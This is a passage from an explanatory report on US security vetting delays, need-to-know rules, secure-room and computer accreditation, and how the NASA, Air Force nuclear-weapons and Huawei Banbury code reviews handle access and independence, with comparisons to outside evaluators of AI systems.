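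Older and government-wide figures look better but measure different things. *How long does it take to get a clearance* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) reports contractor times for the last three months of 2025, excluding the slowest 10% of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's times for January to March 2026 also exclude the slowest 10%, and they cover soldiers and civil servants as well as contractors. *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) points out that the large number of military recruits makes those averages quite different from contractors'.

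| Who | Cases counted | Top Secret or high-risk | Secret or moderate-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, latest figures | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole government, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |

An outside verifier should plan around the top row. Even the government-wide times are about twice the official targets of 75 and 40 days.

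Older statistics on clearances are not fully reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 figures that seven agencies had reported for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the timing errors came from a faulty calculation method that made clearances look faster than they were from 2020 to 2024. Agencies have since corrected the method.

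The backlog is growing again. The council's main report gives 121,000 pending DCSA investigations for April to June 2026, up from 101,000 the quarter before. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the number above 152,000 for the same quarter and does not explain the difference. Both attribute the growth to rising demand and follow-up work on continuous vetting alerts. The second reports that follow-up cases tripled in the quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Continuous vetting, which replaced reinvestigations, now needs the same investigators as new applications.

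Cases also wait at the decision stage. In March 2026 DCSA told the advisory committee that its adjudication backlog had reached 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases because investigators had been clearing their own backlog and passing the cases on.

DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported that the agency uses AI for very small decisions, which it then passes up to a human. Average times for whole cases do not yet show anything close to a drop from months to hours. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported that about 250 prospective hires at the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency were waiting for clearance in September.

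The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision, although only around half of agencies supplied data. Starting work doesn't necessarily give them access to classified information, so an analyst whose whole task is classified might have little to do.

### How many people are refused

Very few applicants get a formal refusal. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told the advisory committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

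There is no reliable current denial rate for new applicants alone. Jones found that DCSA's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and denied or revoked 1,810, or 0.22%, but those cases included other kinds of vetting and people who already had clearances. In 2015, the last year for which the government named individual agencies, the CIA denied 8.5% of initial cases and the State Department 0.1%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the State Department and FBI could stop processing unsuitable people at an earlier stage and did not count them as denied a clearance.

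Financial problems are the most common reason for refusal in the available data. The only public breakdown that Jones found covers 486 contractors denied in 2017, all of whom had earlier received a decision on interim access. Financial problems came up in 378 of those cases and foreign influence in 33. This suggests that the analyst's old credit card debt is a greater risk to her application than her husband's foreign ties, although the figures do not include how many people with debts or foreign spouses were approved.

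### Whether vetting stops leaks

Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, held a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of National Security Agency files in 2013 and gave many of them to journalists. A private company, USIS, had reinvestigated him in 2011. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which ran background investigations at the time, told the US Senate there might have been problems with that reinvestigation. The Justice Department later accused USIS of submitting about 665,000 investigations without the required quality review.

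A better investigation might still have missed Snowden. He said he acted because he objected to mass surveillance, and a check for debts, crimes and foreign ties is not designed to find such an objection, particularly one that develops after the check. President Obama's review group on surveillance recommended ongoing instead of periodic vetting in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), but the government took more than 12 years to retire periodic reinvestigations.

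Jack Teixeira, a young technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in online chat groups until his arrest in April 2023, and was later sentenced to 15 years in prison. The Air Force inspector general mainly blamed Teixeira, but also his unit. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and some deliberately did not report all they knew. The inspector general thought a proper report could have stopped the leaks months earlier. Continuous vetting would not have made up for the missing reports, because it checks outside records, which do not show what someone reads at work.

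Two notorious failures are weak evidence about a system that covers millions of people, and the broader evidence is also thin. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, partly because the government had no measures of how good its investigations were. Defense Department researchers have compiled histories of more than 200 Americans who spied, but these cannot show how many loyal people had the same debts, grudges or foreign relatives.

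Rare events are also very hard to predict. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. On generous assumptions about accuracy, a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A more lenient setting would fail just 38 loyal employees but miss eight of the ten spies. The same problem applies to any warning sign that is common among honest people, such as debt.

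Defenders of vetting reply that leak counts leave out the people vetting keeps away from secrets. Some never apply because they know they would fail or have to reveal something, and others drop out or get rejected. This is a fair point, and the 98% approval rate doesn't answer it, since that rate also leaves out people who never apply.

There is some evidence that full investigations find problems that quicker checks miss. Of the 486 contractors in the 2017 figures, 165 had already received interim access, and 151 of those had undisclosed problems that came to light only in the full investigation. This is a good reason to be careful with interim access, though it does not show that any of the 151 would have leaked.

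The government could test the defenders' argument better than it has. Adjudicators must record when they approve someone who doesn't meet the normal standards. Researchers could compare that group's later misconduct with that of people who passed easily. If the two groups behave equally well, the standards are probably stricter than necessary, at least near the borderline.

Vetting also creates a risk, because it gathers the most damaging facts about trusted people in one place. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, cannot be changed. A foreign intelligence service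 could use such files to find people with debts or relatives abroad, the same weaknesses the investigators had been looking for.

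## Limiting what verifiers see and accrediting the rooms they work in

An outside verifier with a facility clearance and cleared staff still has to show that each person needs the information they ask to see. It then has to find a room and a computer that the government has approved for the work.

### Who decides need-to-know

The person who holds the information usually decides who needs it. Under the eCFR text, when a cleared outsider visits a contractor, the person disclosing the information judges whether the visitor has a need to know. That judgment normally rests on a contract between the two organisations. Without one, the visitor's organisation must genuinely need the information to serve a government agency's purpose.

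Contracts leave room for argument about what a reviewer may see. Suppose one allows a reviewer to check "the guidance software" of a missile. That clearly includes the source code, but the engineer who meets the reviewer still has to decide whether it includes old test results, discarded designs and her team's messages about a bug they chose not to fix. A careful reviewer would want all of these.

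Classified information from another agency's contract is harder to get, because the contractor may not pass it to the reviewer's agency unless the agency that controls its classification agrees. If part of the missile came from an Air Force project, a Navy reviewer may need the Air Force's permission as well.

### Special access programmes

A special access programme has tighter access rules than its classification level requires, and only a senior official with specific authority can create one. The programme's contract sets most of the rules. A contractor must accept those security terms before it can negotiate about taking part.

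A reviewer therefore needs another approval on top of the clearance. Someone in the programme has to approve each person by name, and can turn down a person with a Top Secret clearance because the programme already has enough people. The government does not acknowledge that some of these programmes exist, so a reviewer outside one may not know that a component is missing from the material.

Sensitive compartmented information, the intelligence material that carries a lifelong duty of prepublication review, works similarly. An agency nominates the person and then formally briefs them, a step officials call indoctrination. The process can take a long time. According to ISOO, a Pentagon official told the industrial security advisory committee in March 2026 that an Air Force pilot scheme had cut processing times by 60 to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work. Contractors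 complained at the same meeting that the military departments had made no progress for over a year on letting companies do more of the briefings.

### How a cleared outsider visits

Contractors are supposed to keep classified visits to a minimum. The host first has to decide that the visit is necessary and would be pointless without classified information. It then looks up the visitor's clearance in a government database. If no database is available, the visitor's employer sends a visit authorisation letter, which gives:

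- the visitor's name, date and place of birth, citizenship and clearance
- the employer's own clearance level
- the person they will visit, the dates and the reason

On the day, the host checks the visitor's identity and limits what they see to the purpose of the visit.

Reviewers who stay for weeks or months have to follow the host's security procedures. The host cannot make government employees who oversee a purchasing programme give up control of their notes and other work. The eCFR text does not give a private company's reviewers this protection, so their contract should provide it.

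### When the developer controls the checker's access

These rules can let a company under review help decide what its reviewers see. Its staff may have honest reasons for refusing a request, since an engineer could lose her clearance for disclosing too much but will probably only annoy the reviewer by disclosing too little. But refusing access can also hide embarrassing code, and the reviewer can't tell whether the code is secret or just embarrassing without seeing it.

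The best remedy is to settle access in the contract, before there are any problems to hide. The contracting agency can list the source code, test records, problem reports and staff that reviewers may consult, as NASA does when it requires developers to deliver their code. No list will cover everything, so the contract could also make access the default and require the developer to give written reasons for any refusal.

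If a dispute arises anyway, the visit rules contain no appeal procedure, so in practice the reviewer has to go to the contracting agency, which wrote the contract and can clarify or change it. This works less well if the official who hears the complaint also needs the project to finish on time, which is one reason to have reviewers answer to a different manager.

An agency could also decide from the start who needs to know, instead of leaving that to the developer. The government agency that authorises a classified conference, or someone it appoints, already does this. There is no obvious reason why a review of a weapon's software should give the checker less protection than a conference gives its audience. However, a distant official may understand the material less well than the engineer does.

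Verifiers should state in their findings what they were still not allowed to see. GAO's auditing standards require government auditors to report significant limits on their work, including refusals of access. A software reviewer should likewise name the withheld modules and the conclusions they affect, because "no serious errors in the 80% of the code we examined" is a much weaker finding than "no serious errors". But if the existence of the withheld part is classified, the warning about it is classified too, and readers of the unclassified report may never learn of the gap.

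### Three kinds of secure room

Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, puts the number of secure areas at private companies at more than ten thousand. Most of them look like ordinary offices, apart from heavy doors, odd locks and an absence of phones. Fisher manages security for the aerospace company Honeywell. The rooms fall into three main groups:

| Room | What it is for | Who approves it | How it differs |
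|---|---|---|---|
| Closed area, or open storage area | Ordinary classified material that is too bulky or too much in use to lock in a safe | DCSA, or the contractor itself under DCSA's procedures | Strong walls, locks and alarms |
| SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) | Sensitive compartmented information | An accrediting official at an intelligence agency, or at a military department's intelligence arm | Adds protection against eavesdropping and leaking electronic signals |
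| Special access programme facility | Material from a special access programme | An accrediting official for special access programmes | Built much like a SCIF but approved separately |

The third kind of room causes some confusion because it can also be a SCIF. In that case the construction is the same but the accreditation process is different, according to slides from the US Navy's construction command, NAVFAC (2022). The Defense Department has separate manuals for the two, according to a training presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers, SAME (2026). A builder can therefore satisfy one official and still have to wait for another.

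Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas, the simplest of these rooms, by following DCSA's procedures, according to ISOO. A verifier whose work stays at Secret level may therefore avoid the slowest part of the system.

### How a SCIF gets accredited

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the basic rule in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 705. Nobody may process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information outside an accredited facility (SCIF). A companion document, the *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, gives the building details.

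**Sponsor.** A company needs a government sponsor, normally the agency behind its classified contract. The sponsor must also establish that a new room is necessary. Another set of Navy slides, from NAVFAC (2022), describes this "concept approval" as certifying a need that no existing SCIF can meet. Adamo Security, which sells secure construction, warns that if a company starts building without the accrediting official's approval, the government has no obligation to accredit the room, even if it is built to the right standard.

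A site security manager writes a **construction security plan** for protecting the site during construction. It covers matters such as who may enter and how to guard the building materials, since a builder could hide a microphone inside a wall before the room holds any secrets.

**Walls and sound.** A typical wall has steel studs, several layers of plasterboard and often a layer of plywood or metal mesh to slow anyone cutting through. It runs from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, because a wall that stopped at the ceiling tiles would let people listen or climb over the top. At the standard level of soundproofing, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferencing need more soundproofing.

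**Electronic signals.** Computers and cables give off faint signals that an eavesdropper may be able to read from outside. TEMPEST is the government's name for work on this problem. A specialist TEMPEST authority advises on the risk. SAME (2024) distinguishes this role from the accrediting official's. Possible measures include shielded cables, filters on power lines and metal-lined walls.

**Alarms.** The industrial security manual has its own alarm rules, based partly on the same directive. A certified company installs sensors on doors and accessible windows, and motion detectors along an intruder's likely path. Staff with Secret clearances monitor the alarms. The system must be on whenever no cleared person is in the area, and the monitoring station keeps a record of each alarm and response for 12 months.

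People leave their phones, smartwatches and other personal electronics outside the room. A software reviewer therefore can't search the web at the desk, message colleagues or photograph the screen.

**Inspection and approval.** The builder and the security staff document the room in ODNI's *SCIF Fixed Facility Checklist V1.5*, a 21-page form that covers everything from the doors to the method of destroying documents. The accrediting official uses it to decide whether the room passes. If the official thinks a room should depart from the standard, someone else, usually more senior, has to approve the waiver, because the directive forbids one official from holding both roles. Reviewers would welcome the same separation in decisions about need-to-know.

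**Shared use.** An accredited SCIF is supposed to be available to other intelligence agencies, unless a waiver or exemption applies. The Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), since replaced by a 2016 version, required agencies to accept one another's accreditations. In practice, agencies still need a shared-use agreement.

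*Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, by the government security veterans Spangler and Adler, argues that these agreements waste time and money. Agencies act as though they own rooms that contractors paid for, and other agencies have to ask permission to use them. Spangler and Adler would make shared use automatic. They also complain that officials apply every rule to every room instead of judging the risk at each site, as the directive intended. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't show how often agencies refuse to share, but its argument fits a complaint from industry at the March 2026 meeting, where a representative said that a new TEMPEST risk tool was heading towards rating every scenario "high risk". A tool that did so would be useless for deciding which rooms need expensive shielding.

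### Costs and waiting times

*Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, in the magazine Area Development, puts the cost of building a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At those prices, a 500-square-foot room for a small review team would cost $175,000 to $500,000. Fisher describes the cost as several times that of ordinary office space.

Estimates of the time are less consistent. *Leasing SCIF Space*, by the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), says that accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months, and an industry representative gave the advisory committee the same figure in March 2026. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) puts the whole process, including planning and construction, at 12 to 24 months or longer. These estimates are compatible only if much of the accreditation work happens during construction. They all come from contractors or firms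 that advise them, and a government average would be more useful. Still, people in the business seem to agree that a new SCIF takes at least a year.

The rules are also changing. A January 2025 memorandum required all SCIFs and special access programme facilities in the United States to meet the directive's requirements by the end of 2028. Stolley and her co-authors expected many existing rooms to need a complete rebuild with heavier shielding. On 4 May 2026 the government withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans on which many companies had based their schedules. Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm that benefits when clients keep building, reports that version 1.5.1 of the specifications still applies and that a revised version is coming. Existing rooms may have to meet the revised version, so a company that builds now could have to pay for some of the work twice.

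Borrowing a room makes more sense for a small verifier than building one. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* that the Pentagon plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs that it can send to military bases and industrial sites. Congress has also authorised a pilot scheme that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems without building their own facilities.

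The hypothetical 30-person nonprofit evaluator wouldn't need a SCIF to study an AI company's trade secrets. If a government agency sponsored it to run tests that involved intelligence information, it would realistically have to borrow a room supplied by the agency, because its eight weeks would end long before a new SCIF was ready.

### Approving the computers

Computers need their own approval, separate from that of the room they are in. For ordinary classified work, DCSA must authorise a contractor's computer system before it processes classified information. Intelligence agencies approve their systems under a separate Intelligence Community directive, *ICD 503*, so a SCIF and the computer inside it can need different paperwork and signatures.

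The contractor appoints an information system security manager, who writes a security plan for the system. The eCFR text sets out seven steps:

1. Prepare the organisation and assign responsibilities.
2. Categorise the system by how much harm a failure would do.
3. Select security controls to match.
4. Put the controls in place.
5. Test whether they work.
6. Get DCSA's authorisation.
7. Monitor the system and report changes.

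The usual starting point is moderate protection for confidentiality and low protection for integrity and availability. This is a reasonable priority for the owner of the secrets, but less convenient for a reviewer who needs the system running to meet a deadline.

DCSA took an average of 64 days to authorise a system, according to figures it gave the advisory committee in March 2026. This was well within its 90-day limit and much faster than accrediting a new SCIF. By then it had authorised 548 systems that fiscal year, out of about 4,550 in use. But 64 days is eight days longer than the invented nonprofit's whole project, so the nonprofit would need to borrow a computer as well as a room.

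Authorisation covers a system in a particular state, so the contractor has to control changes to the system and identify any that might require a new authorisation. The contractor also has to monitor what people, including visitors, do on the system. Both requirements are likely to affect a software reviewer on the first day, because a useful review often involves installing unfamiliar software and opening a very large number of files.

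### Taking a tool in and a report out

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a cleared verification company has ten weeks to check a missile's guidance software. The source code is classified Secret and sits on an isolated computer in the developer's closed area. She wants to use her company's own static analysis tool.

The procedure below is typical, but the delays are made up for illustration.

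| Step | Check | Who signs | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst enters | Clearance, identity, reason for the visit and need-to-know | Her company's security officer and the developer's employee who will show her the code | 2 |
| Tool gets approval | Where the tool came from, what it does and whether it weakens the system's security | The developer's information system security manager | 8 |
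| Tool goes in | Malware scan on a separate machine, then a logged transfer by disc | A staff member authorised to transfer data | 1 |
| Report comes out | Classification of each finding, then a search for classified or hidden data in the file | The analyst, then an authorised reviewer | 4 |

The security manager may decide that the tool changes the system enough to need a new authorisation, in which case the decision passes to DCSA. If that takes the average 64 days, she would have only six of her 70 calendar days left. The tool might also fail to start because it can't contact its maker's website to confirm its licence. Contractors have asked the government for guidance on software licensing and updates for systems that can't go online for this kind of check.

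Once the tool is running, the analyst's notes become classified working papers. She must date them, mark every page and destroy them when she no longer needs them. If she keeps them for more than 180 days or sends them outside the developer's premises, she must mark them as finished documents.

Her report needs more care than her notes. A statement that one function mishandles large numbers might be unclassified, but adding that the function controls the missile's final turn could reveal how the missile manoeuvres. She uses the programme's classification guide to mark each finding. She would probably write a full classified report for the contracting agency and a short unclassified summary for everyone else.

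The summary then goes through a check for anything she missed, including deleted text and data hidden in the file. This check matters because data spills, where classified information turns up on an unclassified system, made up 58.9% of contractors' security violations in figures that GAO analysed. Improper storage was second at 11.5%. If the summary caused a spill at the analyst's office, the government owner of the information would decide whether her company could clean the affected drive or had to destroy it.

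This check can also damage the review's independence. If the person checking the outgoing file works for the developer, the developer reads the findings before the customer does. The National Research Council advised simultaneous reporting to prevent this. The contract could instead require a government employee to check the file.

The full report travels separately, through channels approved for classified material. A cleared employee could carry it by hand, with an inventory before and after the trip. The analyst's company can keep a copy only if it is approved to store classified material, and it normally has to destroy that material two years after the contract ends unless the agency lets it keep it longer. If the missile fails in year five, the reviewers may no longer have the evidence behind their findings.

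The delays also reduce how much testing the analyst can do. Suppose each round of analysis takes three days, after which she wants to adjust the tool's rules to remove false alarms and look for related errors. With no security delays, she could complete 16 rounds in 50 days. The steps in the table take 15 of those days. If bringing in each revised version of the tool takes another two days, she has time for only seven rounds.

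She could avoid some of this by using a tool the developer has already installed, but that would make the review less technically independent.

Better planning would help more. If the agency arranged her entry and approved the tool before the ten weeks began, she could complete nine rounds. If it instead let her edit the tool's rules on the isolated computer, she could complete 11, and with both changes, 15. The second change requires a tool with editable rules, which excludes some commercial products. She would also need another outgoing check to take her revised rules off the classified computer and use them on her next job.

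## How weapons, spacecraft and telecoms reviews apply these controls

These controls vary from one review to another. NASA's software reviewers mostly need a government identity card and a suitable nationality or immigration status. Analysts who check US nuclear weapons software follow much stricter rules, many of which keep the analysts' methods secret from the developer. In Britain, the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre where staff with the highest of the usual UK clearances searched Huawei's source code for flaws. Commercial laboratories examine the confidential designs of security products, generally without clearances.

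### NASA's reviewers in West Virginia

NASA bases its Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Program in Fairmont, West Virginia. The agency's web page *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility* lists more than 275 people but gives no budget and no breakdown by clearance.

Under the general rules, most reviewers of NASA flight software should not need clearances, because most of that software is unclassified. They need the identity card that the US government gives to employees and contractors who regularly use its buildings or networks. The government takes each person's fingerprints and investigates their background before issuing the card, but the card does not entitle them to see classified information.

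Reviewers must also be eligible to see export-controlled data, because the technology that steers a rocket can also steer a missile. US export law treats permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum like citizens. A permanent resident could therefore review a Moon rocket's software, unless the contract required citizenship, but could not get a clearance to review a missile's software. Other foreigners would usually need an export licence. If the invented nonprofit evaluator worked for NASA, any permanent residents among its 12 non-citizen staff could join export-controlled projects that didn't require citizenship.

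Verifiers who work on security are the most likely to need clearances. NASA's *IV&V Capabilities & Services* describes a group called Mission Protection Services, which researches threats to spacecraft and tests their defences. A member who reads classified intelligence about foreign hackers to help protect a spacecraft would need a clearance, but a colleague who checks the same spacecraft's unclassified navigation code would not.

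Much of the testing can happen on NASA's own machines. A laboratory at the programme builds "digital twins", simulated spacecraft that run the real flight software, including ones for the Orion crew capsule and the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA's reviewers, unlike the hypothetical missile analyst, can therefore try a new tool without asking a contractor's security manager for permission.

NASA publishes little about what individual reviews find, but it does describe one method, which scores code on about 350 attributes and maps where the risks are concentrated. Reviewers have used it on the Roman Space Telescope and the Jupiter probe Europa Clipper. NASA calls the results valuable but does not report them.

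Vetting is probably a small burden on these reviews, since a permanent employee can go through the checks once and then review many missions. Getting the code has been a bigger problem. More background checks on NASA's reviewers would probably not have persuaded the International Space Station partners to share their source code.

### Air Force nuclear weapons software

The US Air Force has a special review for software that helps to arm, launch or release nuclear weapons. The strictest version is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The Department of the Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) contains the rules.

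Most software reviews assume that errors are accidental. A cross-check analysis also looks for sabotage, such as a hidden function that would arm a weapon without authorisation. The analysts have to show that the software carries out its authorised functions and does nothing else. Tests can show that the authorised functions work, but no practical number of tests can rule out hidden functions in a large program, so the analysts also have to examine the source code.

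The Air Force reserves this full analysis for components that start, affect or validate a critical command and for anything that shares memory with them, since faulty code there could overwrite the critical code. Software that carries targeting data also gets an independent review, but a lighter one that does not look for sabotage. After an update that is unlikely to affect nuclear functions, the developer only has to rerun its own tests.

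The office that manages the weapon system picks the reviewing organisation, and the Air Force Safety Center must approve the choice. The reviewers and developers cannot belong to the same company. If both are government teams, they cannot share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. The office must also report the review's activities to the Safety Center at least once a year.

For three years after reviewers leave, the developer cannot hire them to work on the same software programme. The period is longer if the most recent release cycle took more than three years. The ban makes it harder to reward a lenient reviewer with a job and stops the developer from hiring someone who knows how the tests work. Former reviewers may still join the company to work on something else.

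**Keeping secrets from the developer.** Every reviewer signs a non-disclosure agreement that protects the review's methods rather than the developer's code. Reviewers cannot share their test plans or tools with the developer. When they report a fault, they are supposed to leave out anything that would reveal which test found it. If the fault looks like sabotage, they must report it directly to the Safety Center.

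This secrecy makes sense because a saboteur who knew the tests could write code to get past them. AI evaluators have a similar problem, since a developer that knew their test questions could train its model on the answers.

In Air Force weapons reviews, the reviewers get compilers and other tools from the original suppliers where they can, in case someone has tampered with the developer's copies. At the end of the review, they compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the delivered program, bit by bit. A match is strong evidence that the weapon will run the code they examined. It does not rule out a flaw in the compiler, because the Air Force expects the reviewers and the developer to use the same one.

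The two teams may use the same test laboratory only at different times, and only with a good reason and government-approved oversight. The reviewers must also keep their code and tools in a system that records every change so that its author cannot later deny making it.

The manual's chapters on verification address whether analysts are independent enough to judge the code, but they do not set a clearance level. Analysts still need whatever clearance the material requires under the general classification rules, which cover whether they can be trusted to see it.

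The results go to the Safety Center, not to the public, so outsiders cannot tell how many faults these reviews have found or whether they have ever caught a saboteur. The drawbacks are easier to see. The reviewers have to work out their own requirements and tests for sabotage, even if the developer already has some. They may have to wait for the laboratory, and a developer that does not know which test exposed a fault may take longer to reproduce and fix it. The extra work and delays are reasonable for nuclear weapons but would be hard to justify for most commercial software.

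### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei makes equipment for telephone and internet networks. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, which was concerned about the company's role in important national networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, later took over the government's side of the arrangement. According to the NCSC, Huawei's British company owned the centre, but the NCSC directed it. Huawei also paid for it, according to the technology news site Verdict.

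In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether the centre could be independent of Huawei, which employed its staff. It recommended that the staff work for GCHQ instead, or at least that the government have a bigger role in choosing and overseeing them.

The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, then reviewed the arrangement in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Darroch accepted that there was an apparent conflict of interest but decided that Huawei should continue to employ the staff. The company had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone it did not employ. Darroch also worried that the taxpayer could face commercial risks or even legal liabilities if GCHQ came between Huawei and its British customers.

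Huawei's employees could see far more than outsiders but depended on the company for their jobs. Darroch tried to compensate for this dependence with stronger government control. GCHQ could already block appointments through security vetting, and Darroch recommended that it also chair the panel that chose senior staff. An oversight board, chaired by a GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy, would check the centre's performance and independence every year. It began work in 2014.

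The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) generally required all staff to have Developed Vetting, the top UK clearance level, and the National Cyber Security Centre sponsored them. The process typically took six months, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). New recruits worked under escort until their vetting was finished.

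When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams had to approve it as secure enough for the sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters had to approve it as fit to hold all of the company's source code. An AI company would probably want a similar say over any room where outsiders examined its model.

The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) questions why people reading a private company's code needed such a high clearance. It argues that the code was not very secret and speculates, without giving evidence, that GCHQ wanted to find flaws it could use for spying. A simpler explanation is that the staff knew about unfixed weaknesses in British networks. The board warned that an attacker with that knowledge and enough access might be able to shut down parts of a network. Vetting also gave GCHQ its veto over who worked there. Either way,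 the clearances seem to have been mainly for the government's benefit, not Huawei's.

**Auditing its independence.** Each year the board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. The auditors held the same clearance as the centre's staff. They examined:

- budgets, purchasing and staffing
- how the centre planned its evaluations
- how well the rest of Huawei cooperated
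- how the centre reported its results

They did not judge the quality of the technical work or check who could enter the building or use its computers. The NCSC reviewed the centre's technical competence separately.

The audits were largely favourable. The only finding in the audit for 2018, a low-priority one, was that Huawei sometimes missed its deadlines of 30 days for source code and 12 weeks for hardware. The next available figures, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), were worse. Huawei delivered hardware late for six of the nine requests in 2020, though the board was satisfied that this had not affected the centre's work.

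The 2020 audit also showed how much the centre depended on Huawei's cooperation. The centre's managing director ran its finances and hiring under powers that Huawei delegated by letter. The letter lapsed in December 2020, and Huawei was late to replace it. That year, a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board said that this freedom was vital and that no contract should restrict it.

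The centre's findings are probably better evidence of its independence from Huawei, its owner, than the audits are, because it kept reporting serious problems with Huawei's products and the board published those findings while a Huawei executive was its deputy chair. The findings don't show that the centre was independent of the British government, which directed its work and controlled who it could hire.

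In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board initially concluded that the centre's work had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated".

In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board downgraded its finding to "limited assurance" because of problems with Huawei's engineering, not with the centre. In the same report, the board praised the centre's expertise and said that the auditors had no major concerns about its independence.

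The 2019 report was much more critical. The centre had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Huawei had made no material progress on the problems identified in the previous report. The company promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board had not seen a detailed plan.

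The reviewers needed the source code to find problems such as unsafe memory copying. When a program copies data from one part of memory to another, a safe function first checks that the data will fit. An unsafe function does not, so an attacker may be able to send too much data and overwrite something important. In software for a mobile phone base station, the centre found more than 5,000 direct uses of safe copying functions and more than 600 of unsafe ones, despite Huawei's own coding rules. The source code also contained instructions that gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, which a reviewer searching only for the names of unsafe functions could easily have missed. The board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

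The centre also had trouble confirming that it was reviewing the right code. Its staff read source code, but the networks ran compiled programs, so the centre had to compile the code itself and get an equivalent program, much as the Air Force's reviewers do. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to be practical on any useful scale. Some of its tools could produce different output from the same input, and some of its build machines still contained leftovers from earlier work. In its ninth year, the centre still could not be sure that British networks were running the code it had examined.

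The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which careless engineering could explain. However, the difficulty of matching source code to running programs also made it harder to rule out deliberate tampering in software the centre had been unable to rebuild.

According to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, the number of vulnerabilities had risen significantly by the 2020 report, and one was "of national significance", although Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it. The board again gave only limited assurance, and the auditors again had no major concern about independence, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

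By the 2021 report, Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020 and had provided eight product builds that the centre could link to their source code. But the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security.

Clearance requirements made it harder for the centre to recruit. It had only 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 two years later. The board wrote in 2019 that few people had the right skills and could also get a clearance. A significant number of potential recruits dropped out that year because of the clearance requirements. The centre also removed one person who failed vetting after starting work. In 2020, during the pandemic, one employee was still waiting for clearance after 12 months.

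Because of the secrecy, staff could do their core work only inside the secure building, so lockdowns cut the time they could spend on evaluations. They completed 24 product evaluations in 2020, compared with 39 in 2018. The centre's productivity also fell because the United States had put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist in 2019. On 1 November 2020, by agreement between Huawei and the NCSC, the centre moved into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the blacklist.

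The typical six-month wait for vetting is tolerable for a permanent centre, where a new employee might stay for years. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, so a few months without one new recruit would rarely have ruined an evaluation. The hypothetical nonprofit has only eight weeks, less than a third of that wait.

The centre's current role is unclear. In 2020, after US sanctions made the NCSC doubt whether it could still give enough assurance about some new products, the government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later reported that work in Banbury was continuing but the government had stopped publishing the annual reports after 2021.

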